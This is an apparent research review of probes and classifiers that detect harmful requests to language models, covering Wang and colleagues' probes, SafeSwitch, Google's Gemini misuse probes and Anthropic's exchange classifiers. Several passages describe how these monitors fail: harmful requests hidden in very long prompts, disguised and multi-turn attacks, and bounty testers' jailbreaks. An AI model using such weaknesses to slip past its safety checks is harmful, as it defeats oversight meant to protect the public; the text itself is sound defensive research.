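Models trained to withhold can rely on single words, just as refusal-trained models do. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) tested models that answer questions about what a robot sees. After the models were fine-tuned on examples of when to withhold, their decisions depended heavily on words such as "who" and "design", which had predicted well which questions in the training data were unanswerable. The models gave the same reply to a question whatever the scene showed.

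Broader training doesn't guarantee that the skill will transfer either. *When Silence Is Golden* (2026) found that training models to withhold on questions about dates and times transferred little to other subjects, and that reinforcement learning made the models overconfident.

Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, studied withholding separately from harm by making models refuse questions about harmless topics such as rivers. With most methods, models withheld answers to over 80% of questions about the chosen topic, but the rate fell by 19% on average for narrower topics within it, such as the Nile. With fine-tuning, the rate fell by only 7%, but the training examples had included some of the narrower topics. Some models also began to refuse questions about neighbouring topics, such as oceans.

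Ordinary users and documents can therefore cause both missed and false refusals by accidentally exposing a filter's shortcuts. Attackers make these failures more frequent by searching for them. A developer can look for them first by keeping the question fixed and changing only the evidence, as Zhou and colleagues did. The filter's decision should then change, unless it relies on the wording of the question rather than the evidence.

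## Probes that learned wording instead of harm

A probe reads a model's hidden states, so in principle it could respond to what a request means even when the wording is new. In tests, probes often separate harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, checked whether such probes detect harm or only the style of their training examples. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who wrote *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines*.)

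### Near-perfect scores that did not carry over

The researchers gathered seven public collections of harmful requests and five of harmless ones, with at most 500 examples from each. They trained each classifier to separate one harmful collection from one harmless one. For each request, the classifier's input was the hidden state at the last token, when the model has processed the whole request. The classifiers were support vector machines, which separate two groups with a flat boundary like the linear probe's, but place it where the gap between the groups is widest. The hidden states came from chat models in the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

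The probes correctly classified at least 98% of new requests from the two collections used to train them. They caught between 0% and about 43% of harmful requests from other collections. For example, probes trained on Alpaca's everyday instructions and a harmful collection called BeaverTailsEval caught 34.2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench using Gemma's hidden states, 41.7% using Llama's and 43.4% using Qwen's.

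Since every request in these tests was harmful, a probe that labelled anything unfamiliar as harmless would score 0%. The low scores suggest that the probes, like the star-and-moon network, had fitted the training distribution. They had learned to recognise one collection of harmful requests and labelled much of what looked different as harmless.

### Three follow-up studies

Wang and colleagues first tested whether reaching 98% accuracy on this data requires hidden states. They trained classifiers that only counted short sequences of words, and these did nearly as well as the probes on requests from the same sources. High accuracy on such data is therefore not evidence that a probe has detected meaning. The result doesn't prove that the probes relied on words, though, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

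In the second study, a language model replaced each dangerous term with a harmless one, such as "bread" for "bomb", while preserving the grammar and length of the sentence. A probe that detected harm should class the results as harmless, but these probes did so only 8% to 37% of the time. Something in the rest of the sentence was therefore enough for them to flag a request, even without harmful content.

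In the third study, a language model paraphrased the harmless rewrites, keeping their meaning but changing the instructional phrases and sentence structure. The probes then classified between 83% and 100% of the paraphrases correctly. This suggests that the form of the requests had probably triggered the flags, rather than the substitute words, even though some of those words were odd enough to look suspicious.

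The recovery is only weak evidence that the probe detects harm, because a probe that treats unfamiliar forms as harmless will classify a paraphrased harmless request correctly but may also classify a paraphrased harmful one as harmless. The probe's failures on unseen harmful collections suggest that it would.

The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of XSTest's harmless questions, which contain alarming words. Wang and colleagues conclude that the probes had learned trigger words as well as instructional patterns. XSTest can't fully separate these two cues, since a question about how to kill a Python process contains an alarming verb and is also phrased as a request for instructions.

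Moving the threshold would not fix these probes, because most of the harmless rewrites scored above it and most of the unseen harmful requests scored below it.

### Whether the data or the hidden states are to blame

This result may not hold for probes in general, because the harmful and harmless collections differ in form as well as in harm, and nothing in the training indicates which difference matters. Any learner would use form if it were the easier cue. The LessWrong post *measuring spurious correlations with feature strength* reports that when two features coincide in the training data, a classifier usually learns the stronger one. The hidden states may therefore contain a good signal of harm that the probe never had to find during training.

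Wang and colleagues ran several further tests relevant to the objection. In one, they read the hidden states at different depths in the model. The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, of probes trained on Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval and tested on the unseen AdvBench collection.

| | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma: same sources | 94.2 | 99.7 | 99.6 |
| Gemma: unseen harmful requests | 24.0 | 38.4 | 34.2 |
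| Llama: same sources | 97.9 | 99.6 | 99.5 |
| Llama: unseen harmful requests | 23.3 | 31.7 | 41.7 |
| Qwen: same sources | 97.1 | 99.9 | 99.6 |
| Qwen: unseen harmful requests | 32.5 | 46.0 | 43.4 |

They read the similar failures at every depth as further evidence of superficial learning. That seems right, but the table also supports the objection. At the first layer, the model has hardly begun to combine the words into a meaning, yet a probe there already sorts the training collections with 94% to 98% accuracy. Training on data this easy to sort doesn't push a probe to learn anything deeper. Probes at the middle and last layers caught 8 to 18 percentage points more of the unseen harmful requests than those at the first layer, so depth helped a little.

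Changing the classifier made less difference. On Gemma's hidden states, the support vector machine, a logistic regression (the linear probe) and a small neural network all scored 99% on data from the same sources and roughly 23% to 30% on the harmless rewrites. The neural network did somewhat better on the paraphrases, scoring 90.2% compared with 82.7% for the support vector machine. Using base models instead of their chat versions also made little difference.

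Wang and colleagues conclude from the classifier test that superficial learning is "inherent to the probing paradigm", which goes further than their evidence supports. Their tests rule out a badly chosen layer, an overly simple classifier, and a side effect of chat training as causes. But they trained every classifier on harmful and harmless requests that differed in form, so the training data could explain all of the failures. Testing this would require training a probe on harmful and harmless requests that share the same form, which the study did not do.

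The researchers also plotted the hidden states in two dimensions and found that the harmless rewrites clustered with the harmful originals. Like the earlier plot of disguised requests, this one could leave out a direction that signals harm.

The paper's best evidence that the models can identify malicious requests better than the probes comes from prompting the models directly. The same three models correctly classified requests as malicious or not 96.5% to 100% of the time on two harmless and two harmful collections. Those collections still differ in form, so the models could also have used form to answer. But whatever criterion they used worked across collections, unlike the probes' criterion.

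### SafeSwitch and its harmless twins

Han, Qian and colleagues (2025) got much better results from hidden states with *SafeSwitch*, which adds a probe and a refusal component to an open model. The probe predicts whether the model is about to give a harmful answer, and if so, the refusal component takes over.

A harmful answer requires a harmful request and a model that goes along with it. Han and colleagues found that these two conditions correspond to nearly perpendicular directions in the hidden states, which fits the earlier evidence that models can recognise harm without refusing. They therefore trained a small neural network for each condition and multiplied the results:

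p(harmful answer) = p(harmful request) × p(model complies)

The refusal component switches on when the product of the two networks' estimates exceeds 0.5. Suppose the first network gives a request a 0.95 chance of being harmful. If the model is 80% likely to comply, the product is 0.76 and the component switches on. If the model is only 20% likely to comply, the product is 0.19 and the system leaves the model to refuse by itself. The first network works best on the hidden state at the end of the request. The second works better once the model has produced three tokens of its reply, because these help show whether it is complying.

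The refusal component is a second version of the model's output layer, which turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next token. Han and colleagues trained it on refusals with detailed explanations, written by GPT-4o. It amounts to less than 6% of the model's parameters, and the rest of the model is unchanged. When the switch is off, the model uses its original output layer, so the user gets the original answer.

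This probe differs from those in *False Sense of Security* mainly in its training data. For each harmful request in SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o wrote a harmless version with the same sentence structure. A question about household products that could poison a neighbour's dog became one about desserts for a friend's party. These versions closely resemble the harmless rewrites that fooled the other probes, but here they are training examples labelled harmless. A probe that relies on sentence structure will misclassify one request in each pair, so training pushes it to use something else. Han and colleagues paired the requests this way to keep the probe from learning writing style or sentence structure.

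Once differences in form were removed, the choice of layer mattered more. The probes scored higher in later layers, and only a probe that relied on surface features should do equally well in early ones. In the last few layers, the probes scored above 85% on F1, a measure that combines the share of harmful cases caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Probing each model after the first three tokens of its reply raised F1 to over 87% for all four models tested.

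The table compares SafeSwitch with the unmodified models, a system prompt that tells the model to refuse harmful requests, and a refusal component that is always on. The figures are percentages averaged over the four models.

| | Unmodified | Safety prompt | Always on | SafeSwitch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 70.8 | 38.7 | 2.0 | 8.6 |
| Harmful requests answered (TrustLLM) | 30.3 | 10.7 | 2.6 | 9.7 |
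| Harmless requests refused (XSTest) | 25.8 | 58.0 | 72.8 | 41.6 |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 56.2 | 46.8 | 45.3 | 56.2 |

Switching the refusal component on selectively keeps most of its benefit and avoids much of its downside. But false refusals on XSTest still rose by about 16 points, and the largest gain was on SORRY-Bench, which also supplied the probe's training data.

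### How far SafeSwitch generalises

Han and colleagues report that SafeSwitch also works on kinds of request it has not seen, but their main test of this changes only the training data for the refusal component. With Llama, a refusal component trained only on TrustLLM's requests cut harmful answers on SORRY-Bench from 58.1% to 29.6%. The probe in that test was already trained on SORRY-Bench, so the result shows that the refusals generalise but provides little evidence about whether the detection does.

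The reverse case is more useful because the refusal component was also trained only on SORRY-Bench, so neither part had learned from TrustLLM. Harmful answers on TrustLLM fell from 19.2% to 8.9%. Han and colleagues also tested the complete system on four other collections, where it stopped between two-thirds and all of the harmful answers Llama would otherwise have given. Those fractions rest on few cases, since Llama alone answered at most 13% of these requests, but they are still far higher than the catch rates of 0% to 43% in *False Sense of Security*.

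Both results can be true because the training data differed. Sentence form separated harmful from harmless examples in Wang and colleagues' data, so their probes learned form, whereas in SafeSwitch's data form didn't distinguish a request from its paired counterpart. The comparison isn't controlled, since SafeSwitch also had more training examples, a different classifier and a second network that predicts compliance. The classifier probably doesn't explain the difference, because a small neural network also failed on Wang and colleagues' data.

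GPT-4o made each request's harmless twin by replacing the harmful words, so an alarming word still predicts the label. A probe trained on these pairs should therefore be prone to false alarms on harmless requests that contain such words, and its false alarm rate was indeed higher on XSTest (21.4%) than on any of the other four test sets. Han and colleagues give examples about killing a mosquito, bombing an enemy base in a video game and the history of racial discrimination. They had considered making the pairs more alike, but GPT-4o struggled with subtler distinctions, so they prioritized the quality of the examples.

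The probe also raised false alarms on 9.7% of ordinary open-ended instructions. A false alarm makes a refusal more likely but doesn't guarantee one. Still, because harmful requests are rare on a public service, false alarms there would far outnumber correct ones.

### Training on shared words

XSTest has the opposite strength, because its harmful questions reuse the alarming words from its harmless ones. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used all 450 questions to train and test linear probes, holding out one group of related question types at a time for testing. With four base models from the Llama and Qwen families, the probes ranked a random harmful question above a random harmless one 88% to 93% of the time, compared with 73% for the best text-only classifier. The models' hidden states therefore contain information about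 harm that is hard to get from the words alone, and a probe can find it when the wording doesn't reveal which questions are harmful.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) supports the same point with probes trained for a different task, predicting which capabilities a request calls for. On 220 requests with misleading surface cues, the probes got every part of the prediction right for 60% to 62%, compared with 36% to 39% for classifiers that used only the text.

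But training on XSTest did not produce a general detector of harm. Tsatsos tested the probes on OR-Bench, a collection written by a different method, with 655 toxic requests and 1,319 benign ones that sound harmful. Their ranking accuracy fell to between 67% and 84%, compared with 64% for the text classifier. At their default threshold, they flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic requests, 29% to 42% of the benign requests that sounded harmful, and at most 3% of everyday instructions. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, and some may be wrong. Still, the probes were evidently responding in part to whether a request sounded harmful.

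In the same experiment, Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions but only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's toxic requests, because those received lower scores overall. These catch rates look as bad as the ones Wang and colleagues found in *False Sense of Security*, yet Tsatsos's probes still ranked toxic requests above benign ones better than chance. A misplaced threshold may also explain some of the collapse in *False Sense of Security*, although it can't explain why the probes there flagged the harmless rewrites.

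A threshold can also become unsuitable when the model changes. When Tsatsos applied the unaltered probes from the base models to reasoning models built on them, their ranking on XSTest changed by at most about one percentage point, but they now flagged 38% to 68% of OR-Bench's benign requests.

Matching the vocabulary of harmful and harmless requests still seems worthwhile. When *The Illusion of Intent* removed the most predictive words from the requests, the ranking accuracy of standard probes fell from 100% to below 10%. Chance is 50%, so the probes were scoring most harmful requests below harmless ones. In a small pilot, training on pairs of requests that shared vocabulary but differed in intent made the probes substantially more robust.

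### Varied data and a question to the model

Matched pairs take a lot of work to write, and each set removes only the shortcuts its designers thought of. An alternative is to train probes on many collections at once, so that the quirks of any one collection predict the label less reliably. David and Fomin (2026) did this with 13 collections in *Prompted to Discriminate*, holding out each in turn. Even on some of the harder held-out collections, probes on Llama ranked harmful requests above harmless ones 80% to 83% of the time, and several kinds of probe on a Qwen model reached about 95%. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) reports a similar figure, 91%, for probes on hidden states tested on whole held-out collections.

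These are ranking scores, so they can't be compared directly with the accuracies in *False Sense of Security*. Varied data doesn't eliminate the problem either. David and Fomin cite earlier work by Fomin in which classifiers lost 8 to 16 points of ranking accuracy on unseen collections. The shortcuts that Fomin could identify did not account for the loss, so probes may do worse on new data for other reasons.

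David and Fomin then explored the gap between what models say when asked and what probes detect by adding a short instruction after the user's request, telling the model to classify the request. They read the hidden state at the end of that instruction. The system then discards the instruction so that it doesn't affect the reply. This improved average ranking accuracy on unseen collections by 3.8 points for Llama, 3.2 for Gemma and 0.6 for Qwen, which had little room to improve. On two collections that were hard for Llama, the gain was about 10 points.

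Instructing the model to sort requests into "A" and "B", with no mention of malice, worked about as well. The gain therefore can't come from alarming words in the instruction. This result also makes it harder to argue that the instruction works by making the model think about harm, and David and Fomin do not claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself. The gain is smaller than the differences that training data made in the other studies, which favours Google's approach of training its Gemini misuse probes on varied production data.

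## Google's misuse probes for Gemini

Google runs probes on the public versions of Gemini, its main language model, to detect requests for help with computer attacks. The research that informed these probes, described by Kramár and colleagues, used the hidden states of Gemini 2.5 Flash. The main difficulty was prompt length, because Gemini accepts about a million tokens and probes that worked well on short prompts missed nearly every attack in long ones.

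Computer security requests are hard to filter because attackers and defenders ask about the same things. A student might reasonably ask how intruders got into the credit agency Equifax in 2017, and developers routinely ask for a review of their code's weaknesses. Ordinary programming requests are even more common and somewhat resemble both. A probe that reacts to the subject matter would therefore flag a lot of legitimate work.

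The probes read the prompt but not the reply. They combine the hidden states of every token, taken at a layer halfway through the model, into a single score. The training set had only 3,175 examples, nearly all of them short.

### How a long prompt hides a short request

The linear probe averages its scores over all n tokens of the prompt:

f = (1/n) Σⱼ w·xⱼ

Suppose each token in a harmful passage scores 4, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags a prompt if the average is above 0. A 100-token prompt with 40 harmful tokens averages (160 − 60)/100 = 1, so the probe flags it. If the same 40 tokens appear in a 100,000-token prompt, the other tokens pull the average down to almost −1, and the probe doesn't flag it even though the request is just as harmful.

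An attention probe uses a weighted average, so that important tokens can count for more. It passes each hidden state through a small neural network to get a new list of numbers, yⱼ, then computes

f = Σₕ [ Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ)(vₕ·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(qₕ·yⱼ) ]

Here vₕ·yⱼ is the token's score and exp(qₕ·yⱼ) is its weight. Training sets the lists q and v. The probe adds up the results of several *heads*, numbered h, each with its own q and v.

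This solves the problem only for shorter prompts. If each harmful token in the example has 100 times the weight of an ordinary one, a single head gives the short prompt a score of 3.9. But the long prompt still gets −0.8, because its 99,960 ordinary tokens together outweigh the 40 harmful ones.

The real probes failed in the same way. The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and 99.1% of long ones, while the attention probe missed 10.0% and 87.9%. In the main results, the attention probe flagged none of the long harmless prompts, although Kramár and colleagues write that attention weighting causes false alarms on long text.

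### Taking the maximum

Their first remedy, *MultiMax*, keeps only the highest-scoring token for each head:

f = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

In the example, the maximum is 4 in both prompts. Adding harmless text can't lower the maximum, but it can raise it. Suppose one harmless token in 100,000 scores above the threshold. A harmless prompt of 100 tokens then has a 0.1% chance of causing a false alarm, while one of 900,000 tokens would contain about nine high-scoring tokens and almost certainly cause a false alarm.

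One version of MultiMax missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. A version with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82.1% of the harmless prompts, which would make it useless for anyone working with a large codebase.

A compromise is to average over short windows and take the highest average. For a window of w tokens ending at token t, each head computes

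v̄ₜ = (αₜ₋w₊₁vₜ₋w₊₁ + … + αₜvₜ) / (αₜ₋w₊₁ + … + αₜ)

where vⱼ is a token's score and αⱼ its attention weight. The head's result is the largest v̄ₜ anywhere in the prompt. Kramár and colleagues used windows of ten tokens, adapting a method from McKenzie in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. With equal weights, a stray token scoring 4 among nine that score −1 gives a window average of −0.5, so it no longer triggers a false alarm. Ten harmful tokens in a row still average 4, however long the prompt is.

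This *rolling probe* missed 3.0% of long attacks and flagged 1.2% of long harmless prompts, without training on any long prompts.

The researchers also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and builds on the versions that score best. Starting from the attention probe, it tried about 2,500 designs and independently arrived at using the maximum. Its final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless prompts. But the search used some long prompts to score the designs, so these results are weaker evidence that the design works on unfamiliar lengths.

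### Tests that differ from the training data

Kramár and colleagues chose which kinds of prompt to train the probes on and which to reserve for the final test, rather than splitting the data at random. A random split of a collection of short prompts would not have revealed the probes' failure on long ones, because the test set would also have contained only short prompts.

| Kind of prompt | Used in training | Used to choose thresholds |
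|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests, short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Harmless security questions, conversations of several turns | Yes | No |
| Long harmless prompts, long attacks, disguised attacks | No | No |

The final test included every kind, and even the familiar ones differed from the training data. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for validation and testing came from another. None of the validation requests were about coding but all of the test requests were, which should make false alarms more likely.

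The researchers made the long prompts by surrounding short requests with public code. The harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers also removed 1,711 of 2,147 examples because their harmful requests had appeared in the short training data. Otherwise, a probe could have seemed to work on long prompts when it was only recognising requests from its training data.

This is a much stricter test than a random split, but all the long prompts contain code, so the results may not carry over to long contracts or chat histories. The researchers also chose the rolling probe for further experiments after comparing test results, so the test is no longer an entirely independent check of that probe.

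### Error rates

The table shows the main results in per cent. The last two rows are for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, which classify the prompts directly by following written instructions.

| | Ordinary short requests flagged | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging probe | 1.1 | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 6.18 |
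| Attention probe | 0.3 | 0 | 10.0 | 87.9 | 3.53 |
| MultiMax probe | 0.3 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.4 | 5.35 |
| Rolling probe | 0.7 | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.64 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3 | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 13.4 | 2.21 |

The weighted error combines all nine test sets, including those not shown here. It depends heavily on false alarms on ordinary traffic, so the attention probe scores better than MultiMax even though it misses most long attacks.

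The paper's formula gives missed attacks a weight of 5, but the published weighted errors match a weight of 2. Recalculating with a weight of 5 gives about 4.2% for the rolling probe and 3.1% for Flash, so their order doesn't change.

Kramár and colleagues describe their best probes as comparable to the language models, which is fair given the wide error bars. They also say one version of the rolling probe outperforms all the language models, but its weighted error of 2.50% is higher than Flash's or Pro's. The stronger argument for probes is that they cost over 10,000 times less.

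A false alarm rate of 0.7% is still high for a filter that withholds answers by itself. If one request in a thousand is harmful, as in the earlier example, only about 12% of the requests it flags would be harmful.

### The cascade

Since the probe is cheap and the language model is somewhat more accurate, Google combined them in a *cascade*. The probe decides the clear cases and the language model decides the rest. With f as the probe's score and two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂, the rule is:

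- if f ≤ τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless
- if τ₁ < f < τ₂, use the language model's verdict
- if f ≥ τ₂, treat the prompt as harmful

With thresholds of 0.1 and 0.9, for example, a prompt that scores 0.03 gets an answer immediately, and one that scores 0.6 goes to the language model. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to the language model, which takes more compute.

To find the best pair of thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start by assuming that the language model checks every prompt. They then reassign prompts to the probe, working inward from its lowest and highest scores, and always take the step that adds the least error for each language model call saved. Some steps reduce the error because the probe is right about some prompts that the language model gets wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than the language model alone.

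The most accurate combination sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, though an appendix gives the share as about 3%. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade can beat Flash at roughly one-fiftieth of its cost. The 8% and one-fiftieth figures probably describe different settings, since checking 8% of typical prompts with Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as checking them all. The error bars overlap too much to be sure that the cascade is more accurate than Flash, but it is clearly much cheaper.

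Anthropic had also found that probes work well as the first of two stages. The later system by Cunningham and colleagues sends flagged exchanges to a second check instead of refusing them immediately.

### What the new designs did not fix

The rolling probe missed 26.3% of attacks that developed over several turns, about twice Flash's 13.5%. These conversations begin innocently and become openly malicious only later. Ten-token windows may be a poor fit for such attacks, although each hidden state also carries information from earlier in the conversation. A simpler explanation is that the training set contained only 41 of them.

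The probe also flagged 11.5% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security. That figure is imprecise, because all the published rates for this set are multiples of 1/61, which suggests that it had only 61 conversations.

Kramár and colleagues used two sets of disguised attacks. The first used publicly known methods, and the rolling and attention probes each missed 2.4% of these attacks, while the averaging probe missed 70.5%. The second used new disguises written by a language model, and an attack counted as missed only if it also produced a harmful answer. The rolling probe missed 42.5% of these, the attention probe 43.4%, the averaging probe 47.6% and Flash 20.7%. Kramár and colleagues accept that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to a defence. The second set may understate this problem, because the model that wrote the disguises had no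 feedback from the probes.

The researchers conclude that a probe needs varied training data as well as a good design. In one experiment, they trained the ordinary attention probe on long prompts. The share of long attacks it missed fell from 87.9% to 1.3%, and its weighted error fell to 2.38%, lower than the rolling probe's. The attention design can therefore handle long prompts if it is trained on them. That training cost 22 times as much, mainly because the hidden states of million-token prompts don't fit in the memory of Google's chips. The rolling probe achieves much the same result without that cost.

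The new designs had no such advantage when the training and test data came from the same source. On nine public classification tasks of this kind, including news topics and moral judgements, the ordinary attention probe did as well as any of them. Taking a maximum corrects for a difference between training and use that researchers have to know about in advance.

David and Fomin found that adding an instruction to classify the request, which had helped their simpler probes, usually helped pooling probes like Google's too. Averaged over five versions of the added text, MultiMax's ranking accuracy on unseen collections rose by 4.5 points with Gemma, 2.0 with Llama and 0.4 with Qwen.

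### Why validation gave no warning

Kramár and colleagues trained each probe for 1,000 passes over the data and saw at most mild overfitting on the validation sets. This rules out memorising the training prompts, but the probes could still be fitted too closely to the kind of prompt they were trained on. The validation prompts were new to the probes but short, like the training prompts. An averaging probe can do well on both because a harmful request makes up much of a short prompt.

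The researchers also trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the probe with the lowest validation error. The 20-head MultiMax probe chosen this way flagged 82.1% of long harmless prompts but only 1.1% of ordinary short requests, so the validation data would not have revealed the problem with long prompts.

Picking the best of 100 probes reduced the final test error by an average of 0.8 percentage points compared with the median probe of the same design. Changing the design made a much larger difference. The median error was 6.4% for the averaging probe and 2.5% for the best design. For most designs, some of the rejected probes did considerably better on the final test than the chosen one. Validating on long prompts as well might have identified them.

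### A probe trained on long sessions

Newer models often work as agents, using tools over long sessions, so a monitor has to judge a lot of text. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) trained a probe on such sessions for Beam, a Reflection AI model. Their 52,387 training sessions had a median length of about 18,600 tokens, and the longest had 221,000.

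Google replaced the maximum with a small recurrent network that updates a running summary of the session at each token. It also labelled each request or action within a session separately, because a probe trained on one label per session can't learn to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that follows it.

With thresholds set to flag at most 5% of harmless validation sessions, the recurrent probe caught 93.1% of harmful passages in the test sessions. An attention probe similar in design to Google's caught 88.4%, and Kimi K3, a language model prompted to classify passages, caught 72.7%. The attention probe also flagged 16.7% of harmless passages, compared with 10.8% for the recurrent probe. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions, the attention probe flagged 1.6% and the recurrent probe flagged 0.6%. Kramár and colleagues remarked that attention causes false alarms on long text,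 and these results support that remark better than their own do. Attention may cause these false alarms because an average over the whole session stays high after a harmful request, even when the model has refused it.

Even after training on long sessions, every method became less accurate at detection as the amount of preceding text grew. Alfano and colleagues caution that sessions of different lengths also differed in content, and only 29 sessions reached 128,000 tokens.

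With a stricter threshold, the probe caught 92.1% of harmful sessions from the researchers' simulated attacks but only 72.7% of those from real use. More than half of the training sessions also came from real use, so a simple shortage of examples doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam. Without the probe, 8.27% of all recorded attempts succeeded. Only 0.56% of all attempts both succeeded and escaped the probe. But the attacker never received feedback from the probe, so this doesn't measure how well the probe would resist an attacker who adapts to it.

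The probe lost its lead on isolated security requests, where all three of the language models that Alfano and colleagues tested ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more accurately at low false alarm rates. This probe had learned from long sessions, whereas Google's early probes had learned from short prompts and failed on long ones.

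## Exchange classifiers: reading the question and the answer together

Google's misuse probes read only the prompt, not the reply. In Anthropic's first classifiers, described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, one model checked the prompt and another checked the reply as it was generated, without seeing the prompt. Anthropic trained both on synthetic data. It wrote a list of permitted and restricted subjects, which it called a constitution, and had a language model write requests and replies based on that list.

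This design can miss cases where a prompt and a reply each look harmless alone but are harmful together. In January 2026, Cunningham and colleagues replaced the separate checks with an *exchange classifier*, which reads each part of the reply in light of the prompt. It scores the prompt first, then scores the exchange after each new batch of tokens. If the score passes the threshold, the system stops the reply. The classifier needed no special training, because the existing prompt classifier also worked well when the researchers gave it the reply.

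Other research supports reading the question and answer together. Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, had seven open models answer about 6,000 prompts. The prompt's label (malicious or benign) matched the reply's label (harmful or not) in only about half of the 41,944 pairs, mostly because models gave safe replies to malicious prompts. Only 509 prompts drew a harmful reply from at least one model, and 18 drew one from all seven. Some of the mismatch comes from the definition of "malicious", which covered many prompts that tried to override a model's instructions without asking for anything harmful.

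Mishra and colleagues' classifier results avoid that problem. They trained five classifiers on prompts with replies, then tested them with and without the replies. On a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1 and random guessing scores about 0.04, four of them scored 0.38 to 0.51 on prompts alone and 0.65 to 0.71 with the replies. The fifth, Meta's Llama Guard 3, went from 0.05 to 0.89. A classifier trained only on prompts might have done better without the replies, but they didn't train one. The first third of a reply was enough to reach about 85% to 95% of the full score, so a system can often stop a harmful reply early.

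### What the paid testers found

Anthropic tests its classifiers by *red teaming*, or paying people to try to get past them. Testers received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and looked for a single method that would get all of them answered. Language models graded the answers against checklists based on an unguarded model's answers. Cunningham and colleagues counted a method as a serious vulnerability if it got more than five answers that each earned at least half the unguarded model's score.

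Testers found 13 serious vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to the system with separate checks, and two in 226,000 queries to the exchange classifier. The rate fell by more than half, from 18.7 to 8.8 per million queries. The exchange classifier took about 50% more compute to run because a larger model read the replies. Four of the 13 vulnerabilities in the earlier system worked on all eight questions, and these took an average of 27 hours to find. One of the two in the exchange classifier worked on all eight, and it took 100 hours to find.

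Two vulnerabilities is a small number to base a rate on. If the systems were equally hard to break and every query had the same chance of success, a gap at least this large would still occur about a quarter of the time. The systems also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4, although Cunningham and colleagues doubt that this made much difference. Their two later systems also read the prompt and reply together, and including them strengthens the evidence. Together, the three systems had eight serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a gap that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

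Methods for getting past a classifier can also make the model's answers worse. When the researchers applied two known methods to a test of advanced science, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one and to 49% with the other. The difference worries them because it suggests that attackers could develop methods that harm the answers less.

### Adding a cheap first check

Cunningham and colleagues reduced the computation needed by putting a smaller classifier in front of the main one. It reads every exchange and passes on about 10% of them, much as the probe does in Google's cascade. A false alarm at this stage only triggers a second check, so the first classifier can raise many of them.

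This two-stage system used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier, although a newer, more efficient main classifier alone cut compute threefold. Testers found five serious vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, about the same rate as before. None of the five methods got answers as detailed as an unguarded model's to all eight questions.

But experts working outside the bounty programme did find methods that worked across the questions, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The vulnerability rates therefore measure how well the systems resist bounty hunters, and a more capable attacker may do better.

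The small classifier still accounted for about 77% of the system's computation because it had to read everything. A probe could do the same job with almost no extra computation. In the researchers' example, which uses Google's open Gemma models, a probe on the 27-billion-parameter version needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs about 8 billion.

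### Training a probe on a growing reply

A probe that monitors a reply as it grows has to give a score at every token, but its training labels apply to whole exchanges. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one turns harmful. That paragraph then gets the label "harmful" in one exchange and "harmless" in the other. If training treats every token equally, it pushes the probe towards a probability of 0.5 throughout the paragraph.

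Cunningham and colleagues made two changes to the training of their linear probe. The first is to average the scores of neighbouring tokens. At token t, the probe uses

z̄ₜ = (1/16) [(w·xₜ + b) + (w·xₜ₋₁ + b) + … + (w·xₜ₋₁₅ + b)]

where xₜ contains the hidden states from every layer at that token. Like the ten-token windows in Google's rolling probe, this prevents false alarms from single tokens. Once the probe is in use, Anthropic replaces the 16-token window with a running average that gives recent tokens more weight, because the system then has to store only one number.

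The second change is to give more weight in the loss to tokens with high scores:

loss = Σₜ aₜ · ℓ(y, sigmoid(z̄ₜ)), with aₜ = exp(z̄ₜ) / Σⱼ exp(z̄ⱼ)

Here y is the exchange's label, and ℓ is the log loss for a predicted probability of harm p, which is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one. The weights aₜ add up to 1.

Suppose a harmful exchange has 90 harmless tokens, which the probe correctly scores at −4, followed by 10 harmful ones, which it correctly scores at 4. With equal weights, the loss is still about 3.6, almost all of it from the harmless tokens, so training would push their scores up. With the new weights, the harmless tokens together get about 0.3% of the total weight and the loss is only 0.03, so training leaves the scores almost unchanged.

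In a harmless exchange, the same weighting puts nearly all the penalty on any stretch that scores high. This suits a system where one flag cuts off the rest of the reply. If the probe gives low scores throughout a harmful exchange, the weights still add up to 1, so the loss stays high until training raises some of the scores.

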